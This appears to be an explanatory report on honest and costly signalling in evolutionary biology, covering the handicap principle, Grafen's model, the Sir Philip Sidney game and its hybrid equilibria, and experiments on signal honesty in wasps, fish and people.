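Biologists call the 1975 version a fixed handicap because a male with the genes for a train grows it whatever his condition. Suppose 80% of good males and 50% of poor males survive to breed without a train, while 64% of good males and 25% of poor males survive with one. The example also assumes that good and poor males are equally common at birth, that chicks inherit their father's quality, and that sons inherit his train if he has one.

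| | Father with a train | Father without a train |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a surviving male is good | 72% | 62% |
| Survival of his daughters | 72% | 68% |
| Survival of his sons | 53% | 68% |

The train works as a test because males that have one are more likely to be good. But if a female chooses such a male, her daughters' chance of survival rises by 4 percentage points while her sons' falls by 15. The sons could make up for this by attracting more mates, but that returns to Fisher's explanation.

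John Maynard Smith, a biologist who helped bring game theory into the field, raised this objection in 1976. According to Penn and Számadó, three early mathematical models found no support for the fixed handicap, including one in which daughters did not have the ornament, as in the table. A later model by Andrew Pomiankowski found that the handicap could work, but only if the ornament and poor quality together reduce survival by more than multiplying their separate effects would. If a train halved every male's survival, for instance, 40% of good males and 25% of poor ones would survive. Good males would make up 62% of the survivors, the same share as without the train, so a female would learn nothing about a male's quality from his train.

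The result changes if only good males grow trains, because a train then always indicates a good male. His sons survive 64% of the time and his daughters 80%, against 50% for the chicks of a poor male. But in 1986 Mark Kirkpatrick concluded that the handicap mechanism fails even when males adjust their ornaments. Pomiankowski objected that Kirkpatrick's analysis mixed up different versions of the idea.

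By 1990 there were several versions of the handicap principle, which Maynard Smith had sorted into three types. Grafen (1990) added a fourth, the strategic choice handicap, in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*.

| Version | Which males grow the ornament | Why a poor male can't pass for a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Any male with the genes for it | He is more likely to die before breeding |
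| Revealing | All of them | His poor condition shows in the result |
| Condition-dependent | Only good males | He is unable to grow it |
| Strategic choice | All, to different degrees | He could grow more, but would lose by it |

Grafen compares the revealing handicap to a race, which is a better way to judge athletes' fitness than watching them sit in a dressing room. The result can't be faked, so the cost of running doesn't matter. This report calls that kind of signal an index. Grafen treats the condition-dependent handicap as a simplification of strategic choice, because a male that supposedly can't grow a large ornament can usually grow one slightly larger than he has and suffer for it.

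### Grafen's model

In Grafen's model, each male has a true quality, q, that females cannot see and he cannot control. Females see his display, a, and use it to form an estimate, p, of his quality. His fitness, or expected reproductive success, is a function w(a, p, q) that falls as he displays more and rises with the females' estimate. Females do best when their estimate is correct. A male "chooses" his display only in the sense that natural selection could have produced a different rule linking quality to display.

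Consider how much a male's estimate would have to improve to make a little more display worthwhile. This is the marginal cost of display divided by the marginal benefit of a better estimate:

k = −(∂w/∂a) / (∂w/∂p).

Grafen proved that if k is lower for better males, there is a stable outcome in which better males display more and females judge every male correctly. Conversely, he proved that if there is a stable outcome in which better males display more and every male would benefit from being overrated, then extra display must be costly, and k must be lower for better males, at least near the display levels they actually use.

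One of Grafen's examples can be simplified to two kinds of male, good and poor. A male of quality q survives with probability q^a, where a is the size of his display and is at least 1. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to p, the quality females think he has. Let q be 0.8 for good males and 0.5 for poor ones, and suppose a survivor gets 8 mates if females think he is good and 5 if they think he is poor. A good male who makes the minimum display and is thought to be poor can expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 mates, and a poor male can expect 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

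| Display | Good male's survival | Poor male's survival | Good male's expected mates, if taken for good | Poor male's expected mates, if taken for good | Who would display this much to be taken for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 6.4 | 4.0 | Both |
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 5.1 | 2.0 | Only good males |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 4.1 | 1.0 | Only good males |
| 4 | 41% | 6% | 3.3 | 0.5 | Neither |

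At a display of 2, a good male gains 2.4 expected mates from being believed (6.4 instead of 4) and loses 1.3 from displaying. A poor male gains 1.5 and loses 2. The display therefore meets the credibility condition, since only good males gain more than they lose. They do better because displaying reduces their survival less and they are more likely to be alive to benefit from being believed.

The model also has single crossing, like Spence's. At any given level of display and reputation, a low-quality male's reputation must improve about three times as much as a high-quality male's to make slightly more display worthwhile, just as a low-ability worker needs a larger raise to make more education worthwhile. Grafen knew of the economic models but thought biologists could learn little from them, because in the closest one the buyer pays the seller, while a peahen pays the peacock nothing. Penn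 and Számadó reply that his model is nearly identical to Spence's.

When quality varies continuously, every male has to outdo those just below him, so how much the best males display depends on how bad the worst ones are. A male of quality 0.8 displays at 2.1 if the worst male's quality is 0.5, at 3.0 if it is 0.2, and at 4.0 if it is 0.01. Grafen therefore suggested that biologists who compare ornaments across species should look at the worst males as well as the best.

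He also warned against expecting males with larger ornaments to die younger. In the two-type example, good males with a display of 2 survive 64% of the time, compared with 50% for poor males with the minimum display, even though growing a larger display shortens any male's life.

### Where waste comes in

Grafen concluded that his model vindicated Zahavi. He wrote that the stability of persuasive signaling "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste". He called a signal persuasive if its sender would like to be overrated, unlike signals between animals with the same interests, such as honeybee workers whose queen has mated only once.

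The two-type example does not support the handicap principle's claim about waste. For the display to be credible, it must cost a good male at most 2.4 expected mates and a poor male at least 1.5, but there is no minimum cost for the good male. If the train cost good males nothing and still cost poor males 2, peahens could trust it just as much. If it cost every male 1, it would be pure waste and peahens would learn nothing from it, because both kinds would gain by growing it.

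Grafen's proof that display is costly applies to small increases in display. If a slightly longer train would improve a male's reputation and he still does better without it, then the extra length must cost him something. The proof doesn't establish what the whole train costs him. Penn and Számadó say that Grafen's model produces a positive total cost only because he separately assumed that display has no cost for the worst males. They accept that this assumption may be realistic, but honest signaling doesn't require it.

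### The case for retiring the principle

Penn and Számadó conclude that Grafen proved the 1977 hypothesis under certain assumptions and mistook it for the 1975 one. In his model, each male divides his resources between surviving and attracting mates, and increases his display until any further increase would reduce his reproductive success. Biologists explain many other traits by the same kind of trade-off. Penn and Számadó argue that using resources in a way that increases reproductive success is an investment, and looks like waste only to someone who thinks natural selection maximizes survival.

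Penn and Számadó find Zahavi's later defense of waste worse than the original. He claimed that signals evolve by a special process, "signal selection", which favors waste, whereas ordinary natural selection favors efficiency. They object that he never explained how this process works. Richard Dawkins made a similar complaint in 1976, pointing out that if handicaps were valuable in themselves, selection should favor males with one leg and one eye.

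Penn and Számadó attribute the principle's success partly to social factors. Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi after Grafen's papers, and Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. They attribute the rest to faulty logic. Handicap models explain honesty by cost, so readers assumed that Grafen's model, which involved both, was a handicap model. Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon both the idea and its name. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agree that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some incompatible with Darwinian logic.

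In their 2025 paper, Számadó and colleagues say that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. They also cite Malte Andersson's experiment, which altered the tail length of male widowbirds, as evidence that long tails are beneficial investments. But the experiment can't settle the disagreement, because Grafen also expects the mates a male gains from a large display to outweigh its cost, provided he can bear that cost.

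### The case for keeping it

In their 1997 book *The Handicap Principle*, Amotz and Avishag Zahavi argued that an animal that wastes something proves it has "enough assets to waste and more". In their view, signals differ from other traits because the investment makes them reliable.

This is partly right. A mutation that let every bird fly with half the effort would make all of them better off. But if a mutation halved the burden of each extra unit of display in the two-type example, good males would need a display of about 2.4 to deter imitators, up from about 1.7. They would have longer trains and exactly the same chance of survival as before, 69%. When a signal takes less effort, signalers produce more of it, as happens with cover letters when AI makes writing easier.

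But this doesn't mean that selection favors waste. If a good male could grow the same train at less cost to himself, he would have more offspring than his rivals. Each male's train evolves despite its cost to him, as Darwin said. The Zahavis' "because" fits the signal's reliability: peahens can rely on trains in general because copying one is costly.

Grafen's defense is that the basic argument hardly needs mathematics. Females could evolve to ignore a display or to read it differently, so if they keep responding to it, it must be accurate on average. Males would still benefit from being overrated. If they don't exaggerate, exaggeration must be costly, and if better males display more, the display must cost them less. Grafen found all of this in Zahavi's papers and thought Zahavi mainly had strategic choice in mind. Penn and Számadó doubt this because Zahavi never put much emphasis on the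 1977 hypothesis. But they also quote a later paper in which he defined a reliable signal as one that costs a cheater more than an honest individual, which supports Grafen's reading.

A more recent defense drops the claim that honest signals must be very costly to males. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, extend Grafen's model to traits that were useful before females paid attention to them. Suppose stronger birds fly best with longer tails. Females can then use tail length as a cue, meaning a trait that reveals quality but didn't evolve to do so. Once they do, each male gains by growing a slightly longer tail than is best for flying.

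How much strong birds exaggerate depends on how quickly the best tail length for flying increases with quality. If it increases a lot, a weak bird that copies a strong one has to fly with a tail much too long for it, so strong birds need little exaggeration to stay ahead. If it hardly increases, copying does little harm to a weak bird's flight, and strong birds have to exaggerate more. The table shows the limits that the best males approach in a simple version of the model, in units that set the strength of female preference and the penalty for a badly sized tail to 1.

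| Increase in the best tail for flying, per unit of quality | Extra length grown as a signal | Fitness lost to the extra length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3% |

Biernaskie and colleagues therefore accept that the cost to honest males can approach zero. They place cues and extravagant handicaps at opposite ends of one scale, and say every signal on that scale is honest because faking it would cost too much.

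### Words and facts

Biernaskie and colleagues and Számadó and colleagues agree that signals are honest because deception is costly. Biernaskie and colleagues call this "costly signaling", a label that Számadó and colleagues reject.

Much of the disagreement about whether honest signals are costly is also verbal, because the answer depends on what the signal is compared with. In the two-type example, a good male with a display of 2 can expect 5.1 mates. That is 1.3 fewer than if females believed him without a display, so the display is costly by that comparison. But it is 1.1 more than if he didn't display and females took him for poor, so he does better by displaying.

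Other parts of the dispute are about facts. If Zahavi meant literally that selection rewards inefficiency, he was wrong, or at least no model has shown how it could. It is less clear whether females still benefit from choosing ornamented males if the choice gives them less healthy mates or sons. Grafen found a stable outcome even when females bear the cost of the display, though with smaller displays. But Penn and Számadó cite a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which honest display is stable only if females don't bear that cost. Grafen's companion paper on genetics doesn't settle the question about sons, because it assumes that a male's quality depends on his environment and not on his genes.

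It is also unclear how honest a signal has to be. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) argues that signals need to be honest only on average. If 50 good males and 5 unusual poor ones have long trains, a long train still means a good male 91% of the time. Számadó and colleagues go further and say that a signaling system can last without being honest even on average. Honesty also doesn't have to depend on the cost of producing the signal. Hex and colleagues propose controls imposed by other members of the group as an alternative (abstract reprinted in Bownds 2026, *From Animal to Humans*).

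Zahavi went beyond the credibility condition by predicting that the cost would match the message, so that an animal proves it has energy by wasting energy. Grafen adopted this idea but noted an exception. Bright colors can warn predators that a species tastes bad, but they also attract predators that don't mind the taste. A species can still benefit from bright colors if the predators that matter most to it are the ones that learn to avoid bright prey. The colors are a reliable warning only if bad-tasting species tend to be in this situation, which may happen by chance.

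Biernaskie and colleagues predict that an ornament should be only slightly exaggerated when the trait's best size for everyday use rises steeply with the animal's quality. Biologists could test this by measuring traits in different species. The researchers suggest that this may be why barn swallows' tails are close to the best length for flying, and that the peacock's train may have started as a trait only weakly related to quality.

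## Must relatives pay to signal need honestly?

A parent bird benefits from knowing how hungry its begging chick is. The chick has some reason to exaggerate, but less reason than a stranger would, because it shares genes with its parent and so also loses if the parent is weakened. In 1991 John Maynard Smith published a small game that shows the extent of this shared interest. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, an English statesman who, lying wounded after a battle, gave his water to another soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine".

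In the game, a donor has water and a relative may need it. The donor is sure to survive if it keeps the water, but giving it away lowers the donor's chance of survival by d. The relative is sure to survive with the water. Without it, the relative's chance of survival falls by a if it is needy and by a smaller amount, b, if it is less needy. Only the relative knows how needy it is. Before the donor decides, the relative can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival by c, whatever the donor does.

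Natural selection favors helping a relative to the extent that the relative carries the same genes. Biologists therefore calculate an animal's inclusive fitness, which in this game is its own chance of survival plus r times the other player's, where r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 0.5 for a parent and its offspring and 1 for clones. The same game can describe unrelated animals with a stake in each other's survival, such as a mated pair.

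### When only the needy ask

Suppose donors give water only to relatives that signal. A needy relative gets 1 − c + r(1 − d) by signaling and 1 − a + r by staying silent, so it signals if c ≤ a − rd. The same comparison for a less needy relative shows that it stays silent if c ≥ b − rd. The donor loses d by giving, and gains ra if the relative is needy and rb if it is not. An honest equilibrium therefore requires

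b − rd ≤ c ≤ a − rd and rb ≤ d ≤ ra.

The first pair of inequalities is the credibility condition. A needy relative gains a − rd from being believed and a less needy one gains b − rd, where rd is the relative's share of the donor's loss. The signal costs both of them c, so its credibility comes from differential benefit. The second pair ensures that the donor wants to act on what it learns.

Let a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and r = 0.5. Being believed is worth 0.7 to a needy relative and 0.2 to a less needy one, so the signal must cost at least 0.2 and at most 0.7. The donor's condition also holds, since d lies between 0.15 and 0.4.

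Now let b = 0.08. A less needy relative would gain 0.08 from the water and lose 0.1 through the harm to the donor, so it doesn't want the water even if asking is free. The signal can then cost nothing and still be honest.

The two players disagree only when the relative is less needy and b lies between rd and d/r. In that range the relative wants the water and the donor would rather keep it. With d = 0.2, the range narrows quickly as relatedness rises:

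| Relatedness | Both want the donor to keep the water | They disagree | Both want the donor to give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | b below 0.05 | b from 0.05 to 0.8 | b above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | b below 0.1 | b from 0.1 to 0.4 | b above 0.4 |
| 0.9 | b below 0.18 | b from 0.18 to 0.22 | b above 0.22 |
| 1 | b below 0.2 | Never | b above 0.2 |

An honest signal has to be costly only when the less needy relative would gain a moderate amount from the water. If that relative would gain less, it has no reason to lie, and if it would gain more, the donor would give it the water even knowing that its need was smaller.

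### When honesty costs more than it is worth

Maynard Smith showed that costly honest signaling could be stable. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, asked whether the players would be better off without signaling. If nobody signals, the donor can't tell which relatives are needy. It then does best by always giving if d < r(ma + (1 − m)b), where m is the share of relatives that are needy, and by never giving otherwise.

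The table uses the first set of numbers and the lowest cost that keeps the signal honest, c = 0.2. Each cell gives the relative's average inclusive fitness, then the donor's.

| Share of relatives that are needy | Honest signals | No signals | Who prefers honest signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2, 1.335 | 1.15, 1.325 (donor never gives) | Both |
| 25% | 1.2, 1.313 | 1.4, 1.3 (donor always gives) | Only the donor |
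| 50% | 1.2, 1.275 | 1.4, 1.3 (donor always gives) | Neither |

In the last row, even the donor is worse off with signaling. Without signals, it would also give water to less needy relatives, losing 0.05 each time because the gift costs it 0.2 and is worth only 0.15 to it. Half of relatives are less needy, so avoiding this loss saves the donor 0.025 on average. But signaling costs each needy relative 0.2, and the donor's share of that cost averages 0.05.

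The signal cost needed to keep relatives honest depends on what a less needy relative would gain by lying, not on how many such relatives there are, though their number does affect the value of the information. If only one relative in a hundred were less needy, the other 99 would still each have to bear a cost of 0.2 to set themselves apart, much as a few low-ability workers impose education costs on everyone else in Spence's model.

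Neither player can escape this outcome alone. Once donors expect signals, they take silence as a sign of good health, so a needy relative that stops signaling goes without water. A donor that starts giving water to silent relatives loses out, because it helps only the less needy ones. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare the situation to a coordination problem, in which both players have to change their habits at the same time.

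### Many degrees of need

Need in real animals usually varies by degree. In 1992, Johnstone and Grafen published a continuous version of the game, in which each player's chance of surviving without the water can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each player knows only its own chance. The relative can send a signal of any strength. In the honest equilibrium, every level of need has its own signal, and the donor responds as if it could see the need directly.

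Bergstrom and Lachmann derived the cheapest signals that keep everyone honest in this version. Their formula amounts to a price. For every unit of survival that donors can expect to lose by responding to a signal, the relative must give up

1/r − r

units by sending it. The price is 1.5 at a relatedness of 0.5, about 0.2 at 0.9, and zero for clones. Common interest thus makes honesty cheaper, but only very close kin get it for almost nothing. *One problem, too many solutions* describes a similar result that Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson found in a well-known model of begging chicks. There too, the chick's signaling cost is proportional to the parent's loss, and relatedness alone sets the proportion.

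At a cost of 1.5, parents and offspring would do better if the donor guessed the recipient's need. A donor that guesses gives the water away if its own chance of surviving without it is above 75%. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that both players prefer guessing to exact signaling whenever relatedness is below about 0.816.

Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, pointed out that the game has other signaling equilibria, in which relatives with different needs send the same signal, so it reveals their need only roughly. In the third paper of the series, *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, they proved that such signals can be honest and free under very general conditions, and that everyone is then better off than in the equilibria studied before. Economists call this partial pooling, and it resembles the vague claims that Sally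 could credibly make about her ability.

With a relatedness of 0.5, for example, two free signals are enough, one meaning "I can manage" and the other "I need water". Relatives whose chance of surviving without water is above about 93% send the first, and all others send the second. A relative with a 95% chance would gain only 0.05 from the water. Donors that respond to "I need water" lose 0.13 on average, and half of that loss, about 0.07, counts against the relative because its relatedness to the donor is 0.5. The relative therefore does better by signaling "I can manage".

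The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives at the same relatedness. It shows each player's average gain relative to donors never giving.

| | Relative's gain | Donor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact signals, at the lowest honest cost | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| No signals, donor guesses | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Two free signals | 0.117 | 0.033 |

The free signals are only slightly better than guessing, because 93% of relatives ask for water. They become more informative as common interest grows. At a relatedness of 0.9, relatives with more than a 66% chance of survival would say they can manage, and among clones the threshold is 50%.

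This possibility depends on need having many degrees. Maynard Smith's original game has only two, so a signal that covers both conveys nothing. Bergstrom and Lachmann thought free signals might explain evidence that begging uses little of a nestling's energy.

### Whether evolution gets there

A population might never reach an honest equilibrium, even if it would never leave one. Suppose half of all relatives are needy, nobody signals, and donors always give. With the first set of numbers, a relative that began to signal would incur a cost of 0.2 for water it was going to get anyway. A donor that began to wait for signals would never give any water away, and its inclusive fitness would fall from 1.3 to 1.225. Each change is beneficial only if the other is already common.

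Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, criticize biologists for inferring from the stability of honest signaling that it was likely to evolve. They had studied the question with the replicator dynamics, a simple model of natural selection in which a strategy spreads when it does better than the population's average. Starting from random mixtures of strategies, populations were more likely to end up pooling than signaling honestly, even when honest signaling was the only outcome that was evolutionarily stable by the usual standard. In some cases fewer than 20% of starting points led to honesty.

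Huttegger and Zollman found that even clones, which never have a reason to lie to each other, often failed to develop signals when need was very common or very rare. In both cases, a donor that guesses is nearly always right, so it gains little from listening.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, checked whether these results depended on the numbers chosen. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signaling was an equilibrium, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting population evolved honest signaling. Honest signaling evolved most often when the signal cost little more than the minimum. Although a high cost protects honest signaling once it exists, it also makes it harder to reach.

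Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) conclude in *Maynard Smith revisited* that the game provides no incentive for honest signaling, which is more than their evidence supports. They had pairs of computer programs play the game for 500 rounds and learn from their rewards. In all three sets of numbers they tried, the relative's most common strategy was never to signal, and the donor's was either always to give the water or always to keep it. But the relative was thirsty in either every round of a run or none, so the donor could learn the best response without a signal. Their theoretical argument compares the relative's payoffs while holding the donor's action fixed, but a signal can be worth its cost only if it changes what the donor does.

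### Partly honest signals

In the two-type game, honest signaling breaks down if the signal costs less than b − rd, but signals can still carry some information. Huttegger and Zollman found a hybrid equilibrium in which all needy relatives signal, some less needy ones do too, and donors respond only some of the time.

This example keeps the first set of numbers, except that only 10% of relatives are needy and the signal costs 0.1, half the honest minimum. Out of 100 relatives, the 10 needy ones signal, and so do 40 of the other 90. A signal therefore comes from a needy relative 20% of the time, which makes giving and keeping equally good for the donor. Donors give water in response to half of all signals. A less needy relative that signals gains 0.2 half of the time and loses 0.1 every time, so on average it does equally well whether or not it signals.

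If more of the less needy relatives signaled, donors would do better to keep their water. Signaling would then no longer be worthwhile, so false signals would become rarer and donors would start to respond again. In the replicator dynamics, the two populations therefore cycle around the equilibrium, and nearby populations that include other strategies move toward the same cycles.

Changing the price of the signal has an unexpected effect:

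| Cost of the signal | Less needy relatives that signal | Signals that donors respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.18 | 44% | 90% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.7 | None | All |

When a signal costs less, donors respond to it less often, which keeps lying from becoming profitable, so lying doesn't increase. The number of false signals is whatever leaves donors indifferent between giving water and keeping it, and that depends on what the water is worth to each side.

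In a hybrid equilibrium, closer kinship doesn't make signals more honest either. If relatedness rose from 0.5 to 0.55, donors would mind less about giving water to a relative that could do without it, and would tolerate 69 false signals per 100 relatives instead of 40. They would also respond slightly more often, to 53% of signals.

A hybrid equilibrium also requires that donors would keep the water if they did not know whether the relative was needy. In this example, that requires fewer than 20% of relatives to be needy. When need is more common, donors give without being asked, so a low-cost signal serves no purpose.

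Scientists had struggled to explain how evolution could arrive at honest signals so costly that both sides would be better off without them. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger offered partial honesty as an answer, because it is stable with both cheap and costly signals and simulated populations can reach it. Later simulations also suggest that partial honesty is easier to reach than full honesty. Kane and Zollman gave relatives two signals, one costly enough to be honest and one too cheap, and again drew 1,000 random versions of the game. In the vast majority, populations were more likely to reach the partly honest hybrid equilibrium with the cheap signal than full honesty with the costly one. Full honesty was more likely only when the costly signal was barely costly and the cheap one was almost free.

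Partially honest signaling can leave one side worse off than if nobody signaled. In the example with a cost of 0.1, relatives average 1.175 and donors average 1.3. If nobody signaled and donors never gave, relatives would average 1.15 and donors 1.325. Donors gain nothing on average by responding, because giving and keeping are equally good when a signal arrives, and they still bear a share of their relatives' signaling costs. Both sides would do better with a completely honest signal that cost 0.2.

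Kane and Zollman's "vast majority" is also a share of randomly chosen costs and benefits, and real animals' values may be concentrated in an unusual part of the range. Their model assumed infinitely large populations with no mutations. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria in a discrete signaling game* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) relaxed the first assumption by simulating individual animals subject to chance, and found that hybrid equilibria could still evolve and last over a range of signal costs. Nobody has worked out whether a similar equilibrium exists when need and signals vary continuously.

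The result isn't limited to relatives. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner applied the replicator dynamics to Spence's education game and found that populations rarely reached the separating equilibrium, while partly informative mixtures played a large role. People can reach such mixtures too. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) set signal costs too low to align the two sides' interests, and the signals still conveyed some information.

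A hybrid equilibrium would be easy to overlook in the wild, because needy animals would signal more often than others and the false signals would look like noise. Kane and Zollman report that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger proposed looking for variation among both the young and their parents. In a hybrid equilibrium, some healthy young would beg while others in the same condition didn't, and some parents would ignore begging that others answered.

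## What keeps a signal honest if honest senders pay little?

A male sparrow's bib, a patch of dark feathers, costs very little to grow, yet it indicates how well he fights. A weak sparrow could grow a large bib too, but other sparrows attack weak birds that do. Strong sparrows aren't punished for their large bibs, so the cost of signalling at equilibrium is low even though the cost of lying is high. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses this classic but contested example to argue that honest signals can cost almost nothing, even between rivals.

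### Free for the honest, expensive for liars

In a simple model, a sender can claim any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it claims more. Every sender wants to seem as good as possible, so each claims exactly its true quality and bears no cost.

A milder penalty also works. Suppose a sparrow gains 1 for each step up in apparent fighting ability and loses 3 to attacks for each step by which his bib exaggerates. If his ability is 5, a bib of size 6 would gain him 1 but lose him 3, and a bib of size 4 would lose him 1. He therefore does best with an honest bib of size 5, which brings no penalty.

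Lachmann and colleagues proved that a signal can stay honest without a jump in its cost. The cost must rise as steeply as the benefit at the sender's true quality, but it can stay close to zero below that point. In their version of Grafen's model of sexual display, honest males lose at most about 1% of their fitness by displaying.

Punishment works only if receivers can check the claim. A sparrow can test a rival by moving closer or starting a fight, but a peahen can't test a male's genes, because their effects appear in her chicks long after she has mated. The cost of lying must therefore come from the train itself, and nothing ensures that this cost rises sharply at the right length. Lachmann and colleagues predict low-cost signals where interests agree or receivers can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

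Honest senders lose more when rivals misread their signals. If rivals misread 10% of bibs as one step too large, an honest sparrow loses 0.3 on average to attacks he doesn't deserve. Punishment therefore favors signals that are easy to read.

The penalty must also be large enough. If our sparrow lost less than 1 per step from attacks, it would gain by exaggerating. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models individuals who punish those that have deceived them. In the model, harsh punishment keeps signals reliable, while milder punishment lets deception persist. The model assumes that individuals are willing to punish, but Lachmann and colleagues left open why they would be, since attacking a cheat takes time and risks injury.

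### Why words can be cheap

People often believe each other's words even when their interests conflict. Lachmann and colleagues explain why the cost of producing a signal couldn't keep language honest. Suppose a man asks a relative for food in a language with separate words for foods and numbers. To stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, the word "two" would have to cost him as much as an extra goat is worth to him. But then nobody would ask for two apples, because saying "two" would cost more than the extra apple is worth.

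Listeners can solve this problem by punishing whole claims. If a dealer says that a car gets 30 miles per gallon and it gets 20, the buyer may sue or warn other people. If the dealer says 10, the buyer probably won't mind, though that is just as false. Such claims take little effort to make, but they aren't cheap talk in the sense used here, because the buyer can check them and punish the dealer for lying.

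Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals when they will meet only once, when nobody can verify the claim, or when the gain from lying would exceed the expected punishment.

### Why the equilibrium cost can be zero or negative

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derive a general formula for the costs that would keep a signal honest, and find that honest senders can even benefit directly from signaling. Consider a chick whose parent would give it ẑ worms if the parent knew how hungry it was. The chick asks for z worms, which are worth B(z) to it. Begging also has a direct effect on the chick, T(z), which can be harmful or beneficial. Honest begging is stable if, near ẑ,

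T(z) = D − B′ × (z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε) × (z − ẑ)²,

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. Adding the value of the worms gives the chick's total payoff:

B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)².

This is highest when the chick asks for exactly ẑ, whatever the value of D. D is the direct effect of begging on an honest chick, so a negative D is an equilibrium cost and a positive D is a benefit.

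Suppose the parent would give 4 worms, each worth 2 to the chick, and ε is 1. The last three columns show the chick's total payoff.

| Worms requested | Value of the worms | If honest begging costs 3 | If honest begging is free | If honest begging brings a benefit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

In every column, the chick does best by asking for 4. A fifth worm is worth 2, but begging for it costs an extra 3. The chick gains or loses D whatever it asks for, so D doesn't affect its choice. Számadó and colleagues show that costs can also be zero or negative when survival and mating success are multiplied together, as they are in Grafen's model.

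One could object that an amount the chick gains or loses regardless of what it asks for is not a cost of the signal. Earlier models, including Grafen's, set this amount by assuming that the lowest-quality senders bear no cost and that stronger signals are always more costly. The formula from Számadó and colleagues also applies only near an honest equilibrium and doesn't show that a population would reach one.

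### A test with students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. A computer assigned each sender "high quality" or "low quality", and the sender then chose one of two symbols. A receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a prize of 1,200 forints. The receiver earned as much for giving the prize to a high-quality sender as for refusing it to a low-quality one.

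The experiment varied how much more one symbol, the "high" signal, cost than the other. It separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for sending the high signal, paid nothing, or received 100 forints.

| Extra cost of the high signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either type | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 200 for high quality, 1,500 for low quality | 71% | 58% |

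Only the last row satisfies the credibility condition, because the prize is worth more than 200 and less than 1,500. Making honest senders pay had no significant effect on honesty. Across all the treatments, 60% of signals were honest when high-quality senders paid for the high signal, 57% when it was free and 59% when they received money for it.

But even the negative cost involved a sacrifice. Under the last row's costs, high-quality senders received 100 for the high signal but would have received 300 for the other one, so they gave up 200 for a chance at the prize.

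The experiment was also a harsh test of the handicap principle. In one treatment that supposedly favored the principle, high-quality senders paid 100 whichever symbol they chose, and low-quality senders paid nothing. Zahavi's 1977 version wouldn't predict honesty there, because it assumes that a large ornament costs a weak male more than a strong one. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that honest senders must pay than against Zahavi's version. Even in the best treatments, receivers did only modestly better than chance.

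*Why not lie* reports that blue jays with conflicting interests often deceived each other when signals cost little, and did so much less when signals cost more. The handicap principle could explain this result, but if the higher cost applied to false signals too, so could the theory that the cost of lying keeps signals honest.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A lie can also fail because the sender can't fake the signal convincingly. The philosophers Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman argue that the difference between an index, which can't be faked, and a fakeable signal is one of degree. Suppose a weak animal would gain 10 by passing for a strong one. If its imitation always succeeded, the display would have to cost it 10 to deter it. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, a cost of 1 would be enough. If no attempt succeeded, the display would be an index and would need no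 cost.

Számadó and colleagues add that calling a signal unfakeable leaves open why animals haven't evolved a way to fake it.

### Whose cost did biologists measure?

One way to test whether the cost of lying keeps a signal honest is to create cheats and see what happens to them. Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *Socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, altered the broken facial markings that indicate a wasp's fighting ability, and compared how other wasps treated these wasps and a control group. According to Milius, in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, they used model-airplane paint to make the markings more or less broken, and painted the control wasps without changing their pattern. Wasps fought unusually long with rivals whose markings had changed, while paint that preserved the natural pattern didn't aggravate fights.

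A later experiment changed the wasps' behavior as well as their faces. Wasps that looked strong but acted weak attracted extra aggression, while wasps that both looked and acted strong did not. Those that looked weak but acted strong met little open aggression, but their rivals did not submit to them. This suggests that wasps respond to a mismatch between face and behavior, so a strong wasp can signal its strength at little cost.

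*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* found a similar penalty in a cooperative fish with a facial stripe. Fish received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls when researchers darkened their stripes, and 1.5 times as much when researchers lightened them. Unlike the car buyer, these fish also punished signals that were too weak.

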